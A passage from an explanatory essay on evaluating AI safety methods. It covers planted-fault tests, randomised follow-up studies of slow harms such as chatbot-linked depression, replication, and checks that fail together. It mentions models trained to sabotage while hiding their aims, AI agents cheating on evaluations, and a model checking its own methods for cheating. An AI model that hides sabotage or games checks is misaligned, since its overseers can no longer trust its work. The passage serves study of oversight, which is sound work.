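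These calculations assume that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, which is doubtful. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and a model trained to sabotage a company openly is easier to catch than one that hides its aims. A test with planted faults can therefore show that a method is inadequate, but a method that passes may still miss faults that training produces by accident.

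### Following up and repeating the work

Someone has to check later to find out what happens to people after they use a system or after software makes a decision about them, because planted faults don't reveal this. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its software would reject, then count how many repay. The lender loses money on the loans that fail, but this is one of the few ways to learn how often the rejections are mistaken.

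Random assignment can also reveal slow harms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of a chatbot's users would normally develop depression in a year and that the chatbot raises this to 5.2%. Among 100 million users, that is 200,000 extra cases, but hardly anyone would blame the chatbot because each person's depression has other plausible causes. The developer could randomly give some users a version designed to avoid the harm and compare the groups after a year. By the formula used to plan audits, the comparison would need about 190,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few academics could run such a study, but it would involve less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

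It would also require health information that many people won't want to share. The people who fare worst may be the least likely to answer a survey, which would bring back selection bias. By the time the results arrive, the developer will probably have replaced the model. Chen and colleagues expect a similar delay with agents. Failures that appear only over days of work require many long runs to observe, so safety may improve more slowly than ability.

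Independent replication, in which other people repeat the research, is the main protection against faulty instruments. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because its staff went through the records again to prepare files for an outside evaluator.

Whether checks fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose five checks each miss a hidden fault 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,100 cases. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared mistake makes all five useless, they all miss it about once in 20 cases. Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems that do research are especially prone to shared mistakes, because copies of one model have the same training and data. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and also checked them for cheating.

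A good replication would therefore use a different AI model as well as different people. Chen and colleagues have made this easier by publishing their code and benchmarks and by having the agents describe each method in writing before seeing its results. Reusing the benchmarks would repeat any mistakes in them, so the most informative replication would use new ones.
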